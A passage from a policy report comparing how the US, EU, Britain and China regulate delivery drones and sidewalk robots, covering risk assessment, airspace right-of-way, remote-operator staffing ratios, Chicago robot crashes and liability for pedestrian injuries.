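Without any reductions, the flight is at level V, where EASA expects a full type certificate for the drone, much as it would for a small aeroplane. Few delivery start-ups could afford one. The argument about roofs brings the flight down to level IV, where EASA checks the design in a shorter procedure. The parachute makes no difference while the air risk stays in class *c*, because scores of 4 and 5 both lead to level IV. If the company also proves that there is little air traffic, the parachute brings the flight down to level III.

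At each level the company must meet a list of safety objectives covering matters such as maintenance, crew training and how the drone behaves when it loses its link. It must also show that a stray drone will not reach a riskier neighbouring area, such as a stadium or an airport. The authority then approves that particular operation, with its limits.

Under SORA, a company must explain why its flight is safe, and it can get credit for measures that would not count under a fixed weight limit. But officials may disagree on judgements that affect the result, such as whether the traffic data are good enough for class *b*. Small authorities have few people who can check a parachute test. A company that wants to fly in a second member state must also get that country's authority to confirm that its safety measures are suitable there.

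A company with a proven safety organisation can obtain a light UAS operator certificate, which may allow it to assess and approve its own new operations rather than apply for each one. The authority then supervises the company instead of reviewing every risk assessment.

### U-space and Britain's own version

When several companies fly drones over one town, assessing each company's risks separately is not enough, because none of them controls the others' drones. The EU addresses this through its U-space regulation, which has applied since January 2023. A member state can designate a zone in which every drone operator must use a certified traffic service. The service provider authorises each flight before take-off and checks it for conflicts with others. It also identifies drones in flight, supplies maps of restricted areas and warns of nearby traffic.

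U-space services do much the same job as the American data service providers, but companies in Europe have to use them only inside zones that governments designate. The American proposal ties the requirement to the operator rather than the location.

Britain kept the EU's three categories in its own law after leaving the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority now decides applications alone. Since April 2025 the authority has used a British edition of SORA, which replaced a safety case that each company largely structured for itself. An Irish or French approval is not valid in Britain, although a company can reuse much of the work behind it. Many British flights beyond visual line of sight have needed temporary zones closed to other aircraft. These zones make trials safe, but they cannot support a daily service over a busy region because other aircraft need the same airspace.

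### China's separate approvals for the company and the flight

China's main drone law is the Interim Regulations on the Administration of Unmanned Aircraft Flights, in force since 1 January 2024. The State Council issued them jointly with the Central Military Commission because the armed forces control much of the country's airspace. A delivery company needs one approval as an operator and another for its flights.

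The first is an operating certificate from the civil aviation authority. Anyone who flies civil drones above the smallest class needs one, except for ordinary farm drones. The company must show that it has qualified managers and operators, suitable drones and safety procedures, and the authority has 20 days to decide once it accepts the application. The regulation CCAR-92 sets out the detailed requirements and sorts operations into open, specific and certified categories, much like Europe's.

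A drone needs airworthiness approval only if its maximum take-off weight is above 25 kg. Lighter models must meet mandatory product standards. The revised Civil Aviation Law, which ranks above the interim regulations and has been in force since 1 July 2026, now also requires airworthiness approval but still exempts the drones that those regulations exempt.

The second approval is for the use of airspace. Drones of up to 25 kg may normally fly without this approval below 120 metres outside controlled areas such as the surroundings of airports. Delivery flights rarely qualify, because the regulations require approval for flights that a company controls through the mobile network, flights that release goods, and flights whose control is shared between several stations. The company must apply to the air traffic authorities by noon on the day before the flight, and they must answer by nine that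 evening. A company that flies fixed routes can apply for long-term approval and then file only its daily plan.

Cities have less power over delivery drones than over driverless vans. Shenzhen can issue a van its code and open roads to it, but the civil and military authorities decide who may use the airspace, and the city can only make their approval easier to get. Its regulations to promote the "low-altitude economy", in force since February 2024, commit it to building landing sites and a digital flight service, and to coordinating with those authorities.

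Meituan delivered its first meals by drone to customers in Shenzhen in 2021, under a trial system that China's aviation authority had created in 2019. Companies in the trial submitted a risk assessment for each operation. Meituan expanded route by route. In 2025 it announced that it had received a certificate to operate nationwide, including at night. It no longer has to qualify as an operator in each new city, but it still needs permission for the airspace along each route.

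### What each authority approves

| | Company | Aircraft | Place or flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Part 135 | Airline certificate with exemptions | FAA approval or exemption | Each delivery area, in the operations specifications |
| United States, Part 108 proposal | Permit or certificate | Maker's declaration against accepted standards | Each delivery area |
| European Union and Britain | Checked as part of the risk assessment | Evidence rises with the assurance level | Each operation, through its risk assessment |
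| China | Operating certificate | Airworthiness approval above 25 kg | Airspace along each route |

All three systems have a threshold at about 25 kg, but the consequences of crossing it differ. Amazon's MK30, at 38 kg, would need a more demanding certificate under Part 108 in the United States and an airworthiness approval in China. In Europe its weight would take it out of the open category, but delivery drones fall outside that category anyway. SORA bases its starting score for ground risk on size and speed, so the MK30's weight would not raise that score, though it would make it harder to argue that roofs would protect people below.

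The American proposal is the most predictable of the four, because a company can read the permit limits and know whether it qualifies. Its weakness is that the limits don't depend on how fast the drone flies. Part 108 would allow up to 87 knots (161 km/h). A 25 kg drone at that speed has about 25,000 joules of kinetic energy, more than eleven times as much as Wing's 6.4 kg drone at its cruising speed of 51 knots. Both drones could fly over the same suburb under the same kind of permit. SORA would give the faster drone a ground score just one point higher, but the company could remove that point only by reducing the impact or the number of people below.

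Europe's approach fits the risk better but costs more for each approval. That cost matters more to a company with three hundred routes than to one with three, so the operator certificate that lets a company approve its own operations is very valuable. The certificate also leaves the decision to a company that benefits from approval. This is defensible when the company has a long flight record and the regulator inspects it often, but much less so when the company is new. Manna's Irish service ran under the EU rules, so they evidently do not prevent a large suburban service.

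China's separation of company certification from airspace approval has a practical advantage over the current American system. Once a company has its national certificate, it needs only airspace approval to operate in a new city and does not have to prove its competence again. The drawback is that airspace decisions are made partly by military bodies that rarely explain a refusal, so a company cannot easily learn what to change.

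The FAA could borrow from SORA without adopting its paperwork. It could keep the permit but replace the single weight limit with a short table of weight, speed and population density. A light, slow drone could then fly over denser districts under a permit, while a heavy, fast one would need a certificate even in the suburbs. Officials would do the calculation once for all companies, which would still know before applying whether they needed a permit or a certificate.

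## Who gives way in the air, and what cities can still decide

Authorized delivery drones share the lowest 400 feet (122 m) of sky with helicopters, crop-dusting planes, balloons and the occasional light aircraft. In the United States, drones have always had to give way to all of them. The FAA's proposed version of Part 108 would give drones priority over some crewed aircraft, which pilots' groups have strongly opposed. Cities have no say in this rule and little control over anything else in the air, and their powers mostly concern the launch site.

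### The old rule and the proposed reversal

Small commercial drones must currently yield to every other aircraft, under the rule reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*. They may not pass over, under or ahead of another aircraft unless they are "well clear". The exemptions that let companies deliver beyond the operator's sight impose much the same duty.

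Part 108 would reverse this in much of the country's low-level airspace. According to FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), drones flying under the new rule would have right of way over crewed aircraft by default. They would still have to yield when the crewed aircraft:

- is broadcasting its position through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved substitute;
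- is in Class B or Class C airspace, the controlled zones around busy airports;
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- is over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of the FAA's five categories.

The proposal also includes "shielded areas", where the FAA expects no crewed aircraft to fly. These include strips within 50 feet (15 m) of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines (NAAA, *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations*, 2025). Drones there would have priority over all crewed aircraft, including those broadcasting their position.

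### How a drone finds other aircraft

An aircraft with ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast) finds its position by satellite and transmits it by radio at least once a second, along with its height and speed. Anyone nearby with a receiver, known as ADS-B In, can pick up the signal. Delivery companies use receivers on the drone or on the ground, but their drones are generally not allowed to transmit, because the FAA fears that huge numbers of them would clog the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. So even a pilot with a receiver cannot see the drone on a cockpit display. DLA Piper (2025) reports that pilots' groups object to this "one-way visibility gap".

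Detect-and-avoid is the general term for technology that finds other aircraft and helps the drone steer clear of them. ADS-B In finds only aircraft that broadcast their position. To find the others, a company needs cameras, microphones that pick up engine noise, or radar on the ground.

*Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes weaknesses in the ways drone operators detect other aircraft. Cameras can mistake birds for aircraft, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar has a short range and ties the company to one area. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, and most relied on ADS-B In.

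Many crewed aircraft have no ADS-B Out transmitter, which is required mainly near busy airports and at high altitude. Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, says that pilots flying by sight need neither a radio nor a transmitter in 96% of low-altitude uncontrolled airspace.

### One encounter under both rules

Suppose a two-seat plane from the 1940s, with no electrical system or transmitter, is following a river at 350 feet through open country outside a town, in uncontrolled airspace several miles from any airport. A delivery drone with a 1.5-metre wingspan is flying towards it at the same height. The plane is flying at 65 knots and the drone at 51, Wing's cruising speed, so the distance between them shrinks by about 60 metres every second.

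Under the old rule, the drone must get out of the plane's way. When its ADS-B receiver picks up nothing, a drone with cameras or microphones may still detect the plane and turn or descend. Without them, only the plane's pilot can prevent a collision, although the drone company still has the legal duty to yield.

Under the proposal, the pilot must yield because none of the exceptions applies, and to yield, the pilot has to see the drone. The FAA's guidance to pilots allows 12.5 seconds for spotting another aircraft, recognising the danger and getting out of the way. So in this case the pilot would need to spot the drone from about 750 metres, where it would look less than a quarter as wide as the full moon. Drones broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but the FAA intended it for police, and one researcher told GAO that its range varies greatly between devices.

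The drone would have to yield if the pilot had an approved portable transmitter or if the plane were landing at an airfield. The proposal seems to have a gap for landing planes, because drones would need to be able to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Near a small country airfield, a drone would have to yield to a landing plane that its operator isn't required to be able to detect.

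Most planes would rarely be in this position because federal rules generally keep them at least 500 feet above the ground, except over open water or sparsely populated land and during take-off and landing. The proposal matters most to people who fly lower for work or sport, such as helicopter crews, crop dusters and balloonists.

### What pilots and drone companies want

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants to keep the traditional principle that more manoeuvrable aircraft give way to less manoeuvrable ones. AOPA (2025) opposed any blanket priority for drones over aircraft that don't broadcast their position. It says more than 17,000 American aircraft have no electrical system, so they can't install ADS-B Out transmitters. Jim McClay, who wrote AOPA's filing, called it "stunningly inequitable" to make pilots buy transmitters because detection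 equipment is too expensive or heavy for drones.

According to General Aviation News (2025), the Experimental Aircraft Association raised the more practical objection that nobody yet made or sold the low-cost position device the proposal relies on.

*Members*, a February 2026 appeal by Vertical Aviation International, urged helicopter operators to tell the FAA that the rule should not shift risk onto their crews by assuming they can see and avoid small drones. The rule's exception for heliports would not help an air ambulance landing on a motorway. The ambulance would keep its priority over drones by broadcasting its position, but hills can block the signal at low altitude.

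Crop dusters object most to the shielded areas, because they work close to power lines and would not have priority there even when broadcasting their position. NBAA (2025), the business aviation association, wants the FAA to drop those areas and make every aircraft, including drones, detectable, with small portable devices where necessary.

Some pilots who could broadcast prefer not to. They told GAO they feared the authorities would use the data to enforce noise rules. Others dislike being billed for fees based on ADS-B data, and the FAA's administrator agreed at a Senate hearing that the system was not meant for collecting taxes. DroneLife (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill that would ban its use for fee collection. Under the proposed rule, a pilot who switched off the transmitter to avoid a fee would also lose priority over drones.

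Drone companies disagree about how much detection equipment their aircraft should carry. Many operators support the reversal because it would reduce the need for expensive sensors. According to Ambrose, in *Rulemaking Watch*, Wing argued that requiring drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast would add weight and complexity without always improving safety enough to justify them. One drone company also told GAO that a heavier drone would do more damage in a collision.

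Amazon took the opposite view and called detect-and-avoid essential for all Part 108 drones, partly because it also helps them avoid birds and kites. Each company has a commercial interest in its position, since Wing's drones are much lighter than Amazon's MK30, which already carries detection equipment.

The argument about weight is reasonable for Wing's drone but hard to apply to the largest aircraft Part 108 would allow, at 599 kg. A drone that size can carry a camera system, and a collision with it would probably destroy a light plane. The FAA could require the heaviest drones to detect every aircraft without placing the same burden on the lightest.

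### The reopened comments and the GAO report

On 28 January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal for 14 days. It counted about 3,100 comments from the first round, more than half of which discussed right of way. Public tallies had shown more than a million, and DroneXL takes the smaller figure to be the number of substantive comments.

The FAA asked seven questions, all about devices that make crewed aircraft detectable. It asked whether suitable devices existed, how quickly manufacturers could sell them and whether the devices could warn a pilot when they failed. It did not ask whether drones should have priority.

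Two trade groups proposed different compromises. The Small UAV Coalition wanted crewed aircraft below 500 feet to keep their priority only if they broadcast their positions. The Commercial Drone Alliance wanted all crewed aircraft below that height to broadcast, with drones still yielding to those that did. The FAA had already considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet and rejected it because of the cost to pilots, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. Ambrose expects the final rule to reaffirm the priority of crewed aircraft in at least some shared low-level airspace.

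GAO published its report on 4 February, a week before the comment period closed. It interviewed about two dozen organisations, which were not a representative sample. They included Wing, Zipline and the main pilots' groups, but not Amazon.

GAO's findings on portable devices are a warning for the FAA. The FAA had earlier written standards for a simple beacon for aircraft exempt from ADS-B Out, but no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of development costs. The government tested prototype portable transmitters in 2024. The device's position in the cockpit, its orientation and the aircraft's structure each weakened the signal, and the losses could multiply. FAA officials think a final rule would encourage companies to develop better devices. That is plausible, since pilots would have a new reason to buy them, but the rule would take away pilots' priority before anyone knows how well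 the devices meant to replace it work.

Transport Department officials also told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. It misses aircraft that don't broadcast, and it depends on satellite signals that can be jammed or faked. This undermines the proposal, which would let drones rely on such broadcasts across much of the country.

GAO's one recommendation was that the FAA set out who will do what, at what cost and by when, so that drones and other aircraft can communicate with and avoid each other. The Department of Transportation agreed. The FAA wants all airspace users to share their positions electronically and expects the first parts of that system around 2035, but its roadmap had no detect-and-avoid milestones after 2026.

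It would be safer to keep the old priority until a cheap, tested transmitter is on sale, and then require one for flights below 500 feet. Drones would still have to yield.

### How Europe and China keep aircraft apart

EU rules require drone pilots to avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and to stop the flight if continuing could endanger them. Inside a U-space zone, crewed aircraft that are not under air traffic control must continuously share their position with the zone's service providers. They can do this with ADS-B Out, a cheaper low-power transmitter or the mobile phone network. Crewed aircraft therefore have to be detectable, as the American drone industry wants, but only inside zones that a government has designated, and they keep their priority over drones. In controlled airspace, controllers can close part of a zone to drones while a crewed aircraft passes.

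China relies more on separation. Its interim regulations normally keep drones apart from crewed aircraft, and flying them in the same airspace generally requires approval from the air traffic authorities. Light drones in the open airspace below 120 metres are one exception. If a drone does meet a crewed aircraft, the drone must give way.

Keeping drones apart from crewed aircraft is easier in China because it has only a few thousand civil aircraft outside the airlines, compared with roughly 200,000 in the United States. American regulators could reserve corridors for drones, but they would have to exclude many more pilots who fly there freely today.

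### What is left to cities

Federal law gives the FAA control of American airspace, and courts have struck down local attempts to regulate flights. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned a night curfew on jet takeoffs from a private airport in Burbank, California. In 2017 a federal court struck down a rule in Newton, Massachusetts, that banned drones below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission. A city therefore cannot choose delivery drones' routes or heights.

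A city can usually decide where a company may build a launch site, because zoning is a local power. It can require a minimum distance from homes, or walls and landscaping to reduce noise on the ground. Its power over operating hours is less certain. A city could make closing at 8 p.m. a condition of the site's zoning approval, but the company might argue that this was a curfew on flights like Burbank's. The city is in a stronger position if it owns the land, because it can negotiate hours and the number of flights in the lease.

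College Station, a university town in Texas, could do little about Amazon's delivery drones once flights had started. Amazon began delivering there in 2022 from a site near suburban housing. In 2024 the company sought to increase its flights from 200 to 469 a day and to fly from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., which would have launched a drone about every two minutes.

Residents near the site complained about noise, especially during take-off and landing, and the mayor, John Nichols, took the complaints to the FAA. Amazon replied that its new MK30 drone was quieter and told residents it would look for another site when its lease ended in 2025. A quieter drone helps, but it may not be enough if the number of flights more than doubles.

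Texas also bars its cities from regulating drone flights, with narrow exceptions. Nichols could only try to persuade the FAA while it was considering the expansion. Other mayors may now have less opportunity to do that, because the FAA's nationwide environmental study means many companies don't need an individual review. Zoning therefore matters more, and a city needs to set its conditions before a site opens.

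Powers are divided similarly in Dublin. Manna flew over Blanchardstown, in the western suburbs, where residents complained about noise and privacy. The local council decides on planning permission for a drone base and can attach conditions, but the Irish Aviation Authority authorises the flights. EU law allows member states to restrict drones in particular zones for privacy or environmental reasons, but the national government holds that power, not the council. The EU's sound limits cover some small drones in the open category. For delivery drones in the specific category, its aviation agency has published only voluntary guidance on measuring noise.

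Planning permission for a base does not determine how many drones may fly over the same garden in a day, so residents had as much reason as Manna to want a clear national policy. The government could set a daily limit, or let councils set it and require the aviation authority to include it in the flight permission.

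## Rules on remote operators

Two delivery robots crashed into Chicago bus shelters in March 2026. A Serve robot went through the glass of a shelter in West Town on 22 March, and a Coco robot hit one in Lincoln Park on 24 March. Neither crash hurt anyone. According to Audacy's *Delivery robot goes viral after shattering West Town bus shelter glass*, a person always watched each Coco robot remotely, while Serve's robots largely drove themselves and staff stepped in when necessary.

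*Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), from the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the companies' explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at the same time. Carl Hansen of Coco said that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had then decided to steer through the shelter to get round a post. That decision led to the crash, although the operator was there to prevent one.

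Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters, while Coco retrained its operators. The two crashes show that both kinds of supervision can fail, but they aren't enough to show which is safer.

### Driving, watching and answering calls

A remote operator can drive one robot continuously, watch one robot that mostly drives itself, or help many robots when they need it. Driving or watching a robot takes an operator's full attention, so it saves little labour compared with using a courier. An operator who is watching can correct mistakes that the robot's software misses.

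A remote operator who responds to a robot's calls depends on the robot to detect that it is in trouble. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Serve robot in Los Angeles that repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely and that the system meant to make it yield had instead put it in his way. If the software classifies a manoeuvre as correct yielding, nothing prompts it to alert an operator.

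Companies are nevertheless moving towards having remote operators step in only when robots need help. Coco's chief executive, Zach Rash, wanted each operator to cover more robots and help only with harder decisions, such as when to cross a road, according to Food On Demand's *Coco delivery bots update tech and expand to Chicago*. A month before the Chicago crashes, Jones (2026) reported in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that Coco's next model would run without remote drivers. Starship aims for more than 99% autonomy, with remote help as a fallback, according to R&D World.

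Woowa Brothers, which runs delivery robots in Seoul, reports that after two years of service its robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. One operator supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. But a robot waiting at a kerb for help covers no distance, so the remaining 0.8% understates how much of an operator's time the robots need.

### How many robots one person can handle

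Suppose each robot needs help *h* times an hour for *m* minutes, and one person looks after *N* robots. The calls fill this fraction of the person's hour:

N·h·m/60

If 20 robots each need two minutes of help once an hour, helping them takes 40 minutes of an operator's hour. Helping 30 robots would take the full hour.

Calls begin to queue long before that because they don't arrive evenly. If two robots get stuck in the same minute, one has to wait. The figures below come from a standard queueing calculation for one operator and a fixed group of robots. It assumes that each robot calls at random, on average once per hour of running, and that help takes two minutes on average but varies in length.

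| Robots per person | Share of the hour the calls would fill | Average wait | Calls that wait more than a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 8 seconds | 4% |
| 5 | 17% | 17 seconds | 8% |
| 10 | 33% | 46 seconds | 20% |
| 20 | 67% | 2.5 minutes | 47% |
| 30 | 100% | 7 minutes | 77% |

An operator with ten robots is free about two-thirds of the time, yet a fifth of calls still wait more than a minute. If ten operators jointly cover 200 robots, there are twice as many robots per operator, but fewer than 3% of calls wait that long because somebody is usually free.

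The benefit of sharing operators among robots disappears when many robots need help for the same reason, such as heavy rain or a failure of the mobile network. If 20 robots call one operator at once and each needs two minutes, the last waits 38 minutes.

The formula fits the Seoul figures well. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth, and the number of robots per person rose roughly eightfold. Rojas reports that Serve's new navigation software cut interventions by a third, which would let each person cover 50% more robots. A company can also reduce interventions by programming its robots to request help less readily, so fewer interventions are an improvement only if incidents don't rise.

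### What American robot laws require

Several American states require only that someone be able to supervise a robot. Under the Texas Legislature's 2019 act, a company may run a robot if a human agent "has the capability to monitor or exercise physical control". Read literally, the act does not require anyone to be watching, and an agent who can watch but not steer is enough. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* has nearly the same wording, and the Louisiana Legislature's *§210.2. Operator of personal delivery device* also requires the agent to be trained.

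Other states require someone to actually supervise the robot. North Carolina's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires an operator to monitor the robot and be able to take remote control. Iowa requires both the ability to supervise and actual supervision. The Iowa Legislature's *321O.3 Operators* requires a person who can both monitor the robot and control it remotely while it is running, and the next section requires an agent to monitor or control it. Virginia's 2017 law required a person to actively control or monitor the robot, as TechNewsWorld reported at the time.

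Coco has a person watch each robot, which would meet any of these rules. A person answering calls from 20 robots would meet the Texas rule, but it is unclear whether that counts as monitoring in North Carolina. Nobody can watch 20 video feeds properly, though a company could argue that its software monitors the robots and alerts the operator. None of these clauses limits the number of robots per person, so a company can interpret "monitor" in whichever way needs the fewest staff.

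Pennsylvania normally requires companies to supervise their robots in person before they may do so remotely. In phase 1, an operator must stay within 30 feet (9 m) of the robot and keep it in sight. In phase 2, the operator may monitor it from elsewhere but must be able to override it. Phase 1 normally lasts 90 to 180 days. The state can waive it for a company that certifies a safe record elsewhere, and can return a company to phase 1 after offering a hearing.

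PennDOT tells applicants that a company moves to phase 2 automatically after 180 days unless it agrees to stay in phase 1, but the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, requires written authorisation based on a finding that the company can operate safely under phase 2. The statute also bars the department from holding a company in phase 1 beyond 180 days without the company's consent, so it is unclear what happens to one that hasn't shown it is safe by then.

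Pennsylvania requires remote operators to hold an American driving licence, and the department may not add any other licensing requirement. The licence shows that operators know the rules of the road, but not that they can steer a robot using a delayed camera picture. The requirement also makes it harder for companies to use cheap call centres abroad.

Pennsylvania's 2021 policy is unusual in setting a response time. An operator must take control within 60 seconds of an alert that a robot cannot safely yield to or get around someone, according to *PennDOT adds new "Personal Delivery Devices" (PDD) to definition of "pedestrian"*, a summary by OTMA, a Pittsburgh transport association. The robot must not endanger pedestrians in the meantime, and police and emergency crews must be able to stop or disable it.

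In the staffing example, one operator with 20 robots would miss the 60-second limit on nearly half of all calls, while ten operators sharing 200 robots would rarely miss it. A response-time limit is therefore a better rule than a cap on robots per person. It lets companies share staff efficiently and adapts as the software improves. But a minute is too long on a pedestrian crossing, where the signal may change before anyone answers, so robots should not start to cross unless they can finish without help or an operator is ready.

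Los Angeles focuses more on who the operators are. LADOT requires applicants to supply the names and locations of all remote operators, the training modules they use and proof that each operator has passed. The company must keep a staffed operations centre in the city, but remote operators don't have to work there. San Francisco takes the most cautious approach, as its Public Works department requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet of the robot throughout testing.

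### What Part 108 would require of drone staff

The current rule for small commercial drones lets each person fly or supervise only one at a time, according to PocketLaw's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reports that the FAA explained in 2016 that the work needs intense concentration. The agency allowed waivers for companies that prove they can fly several at once safely. Delivery companies with airline certificates operate under the terms of their own exemptions.

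Part 108, which would replace those case-by-case approvals, sets no fixed ratio of drones to flight coordinators. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, explains that a flight coordinator could not take on more drones than they can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, as assessed by FAA-approved standards. The operations supervisor would be responsible for making sure staff have enough training.

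Supervisors and coordinators would need training in the rules and in the aircraft's limits. Crowell & Moring notes that their security check would cover criminal and immigration history. *Part 108*, a blog post by the American surveying company Woolpert, also lists limits on working hours and compulsory rest periods. The company operating the drones would need a principal base in the United States.

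The reference to emergencies is the most important part of the proposed limit. A coordinator may be able to watch 30 routine flights, but a sudden storm could require decisions about all 30 drones at once. Drones cannot stop and wait as a sidewalk robot can, and at Wing's cruising speed a drone covers about 1.6 km in a minute, so it must be able to land or turn back safely without help. The number of drones a coordinator can manage therefore depends mostly on how well the aircraft handle emergencies on their own, and the FAA should test that before it accepts a company's ratio of drones to coordinators.

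### Remote staff in Europe and China

In Europe a drone company must designate a remote pilot for each flight in the specific category, which covers most deliveries. If a flight is fully autonomous, the company must instead make someone responsible for each of the pilot's duties. EU law sets no general ratio of drones to pilots in this category, but the national authority can set one in the authorisation, along with the training the crew needs. Britain inherited this structure and has added graded pilot qualifications, with higher levels for flights beyond the pilot's sight.

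Germany has a stricter rule for driverless road vehicles. Its 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres when it cannot continue alone. The supervisor normally needs an engineering or technician's qualification as well as a driving licence. That may be reasonable for lorries, but it would be expensive for small delivery robots.

In Beijing, a company must name a driver for each delivery vehicle. The driver answers to the police for the vehicle's traffic violations but does not necessarily watch it. Shenzhen's vans have a safety operator who watches them.

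Chinese transport ministry guidelines from December 2023 require at least one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis. They don't cover delivery vans that run on a city code, although a van carrying a ton of parcels can do as much damage as a taxi.

| | Person required | Qualification | Machines per person | Response, stop or location rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas robots | Agent able to monitor or control | None in the operator clause | No limit in the operator clause | None in the operator clause |
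| Pennsylvania robots | Operator nearby in phase 1, remote in phase 2 | US driving licence | No limit in the statute | Control within 60 seconds; police can stop the robot |
| Los Angeles robots | Named remote operators | Proof of training | No limit | Staffed centre in the city; two hours to deal with a stuck robot |
| US drones, Part 108 proposal | Supervisor, plus coordinators as needed | Training and security check | As many as they can safely manage | Principal base in the US |
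| EU drones, specific category | Remote pilot, or allocated duties | Set in the authorisation | Set in the authorisation | Emergency procedures in the authorisation |
| Beijing vans | Named driver for each vehicle | Driving licence | One named driver per vehicle | Remote-assistance platform |

### Whether anyone checks

Regulators mostly check supervision by reviewing paperwork before a company starts operating. Pennsylvania publishes more than most, with a list of companies, their locations and their authorised phases. In October 2025, the list showed Tiny Mile and Avride in phase 2 in Philadelphia, but Avride still in phase 1 in State College more than nine months after its authorisation there. Avride may have agreed to stay in phase 1, or the move to phase 2, which is supposed to be automatic, may not be. The list doesn't show how many robots each phase 2 operator watches.

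Los Angeles collects operators' names and training records, but the regular reports listed by LADOT cover deliveries, routes, collisions, vandalism and hacking. They don't include robots per operator, calls for help or response times. Chicago's licensing department told CBS News that companies must report injuries, a requirement that would not have covered either bus shelter crash.

Beijing comes closest to measuring supervision, through its quarterly reports on interruptions to automated driving, but nobody has to publish them. The FAA's proposed Part 108 could go further. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require companies to record the time, duration and personnel of every flight. If the final rule keeps that requirement, an FAA inspector could work out how many drones each coordinator was handling at any moment.

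None of these authorities appears to publish actual staffing levels, so the public relies on figures that companies choose to release. A city could require companies to report each quarter the most robots any operator handled at once, the number of calls per robot-hour, and the share of calls that waited more than a minute. It could check these figures cheaply by blocking a few robots without warning and timing how long an operator takes to respond.

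## Liability and insurance

Anthony Jonas stumbled over a delivery robot near his Chicago apartment one morning. His eyelid hit the flag that makes the robot easier to see, and he needed urgent care and stitches. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reported that the fall left a small scar and that he was seeking legal action. The Washington Times (2025) had also reported his account by late November 2025.

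Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* may describe the same fall. It reports that an unnamed 33-year-old tripped over a Serve robot that autumn while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said the person "simply walked away" with no visible marks, but that it later processed a claim. Neither article links the two accounts, and CBS News did not name the company whose robot Jonas hit.

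Small injuries like this one are hard to compensate through liability law. A lawyer may take a case about a permanent disability for a share of the damages, but a few stitches may not be worth the cost of proving the claim.

### Whom Jonas could sue in Chicago

The obvious defendant is the company that runs the robot. In a negligence claim under Illinois law, Jonas would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused his injury. The failure could be a remote operator's mistake, for which the employer is normally liable, or a company decision about routes, speed or testing. If the robot was standing still just round the corner, he would have to argue that a careful company would not have let it stop there.

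The company would probably argue that he wasn't looking. Illinois reduces compensation by the injured person's share of the blame and denies it if that share exceeds half. If a jury found that he had lost $10,000 and was 30% responsible, he would receive $7,000.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable if its product was unreasonably dangerous and injured someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. Jonas's lawyer could argue that a softer pole for the robot's flag would have worked just as well. The company could answer that people would trip over a low robot more often without a flag, and the court would weigh the danger of the design against its benefits.

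American courts developed strict product liability for companies that sell or lease goods, but a company that builds robots and operates them itself can argue that it never sold one. If the court agreed, Jonas would have to prove negligence.

Trudy Perez's lawyers have pleaded both theories in Arizona. Perez, then a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, alleges that a Starship robot reversed into her leg and knocked her down as she walked behind it in September 2023. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), she is suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator. She alleges that the operator either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. She also relies on the duty to yield to pedestrians, since breaking a safety rule can help prove negligence.

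The two Chicago bus shelter crashes show how supervision affects what a claimant must prove. A jury can judge the Coco remote operator's decision much as it would judge a driver's mistake. A claimant against Serve would need an engineer to explain whether the design or the maintenance of its sensors was at fault. As companies replace constant supervision with occasional help, more cases will need this kind of expert testimony, which makes them more expensive.

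An injured person may also sue the delivery platform. News 12 reported that a cyclist in Jersey City hired a lawyer to sue both Uber, whose customers order the food, and Avride, which made the robot. Platforms may have more money than robot makers, but their responsibility is less clear. Utah's robot statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, does not count anyone who only arranges and dispatches a delivery as an operator, so the statute's duties don't apply to them, although a court could still find them negligent.

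Jonas would have little chance against the city. Illinois law generally protects local governments from claims over their decisions to issue permits.

### Who has the video and who pays the bill

When a robot injures a pedestrian, the company that operates it holds most of the evidence. Coco's robots have five cameras that record constantly, and both Chicago companies told CBS News that they review all the evidence, including video, after somebody reports a safety problem. An injured pedestrian generally has no right to see that footage before suing. A lawyer can immediately write to the company and demand that it keep the recording, but many people with an injury such as a cut eyelid will not think to hire one that soon.

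In Perez's complaint, for example, her lawyers had to allege that the operator did too little or did the wrong thing, because Starship owns the logs that would show what the operator did.

Jonas's health insurer, if he had one, would normally pay the clinic first and might reclaim the money from a settlement. The robot company's general liability policy covers injuries to people outside the company. Such policies often make the company pay the first part of each loss, so a claim for a few stitches may never reach the insurer.

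The owners of the broken bus shelters had a much easier time getting them repaired. Chicago's transport and licensing departments said Serve and Coco were responsible for the repair costs, and the companies dealt directly with JCDecaux, the contractor that maintains the shelters. Workers had replaced the glass in both shelters by the morning after the second crash, according to Government Technology.

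### How much insurance American rules require

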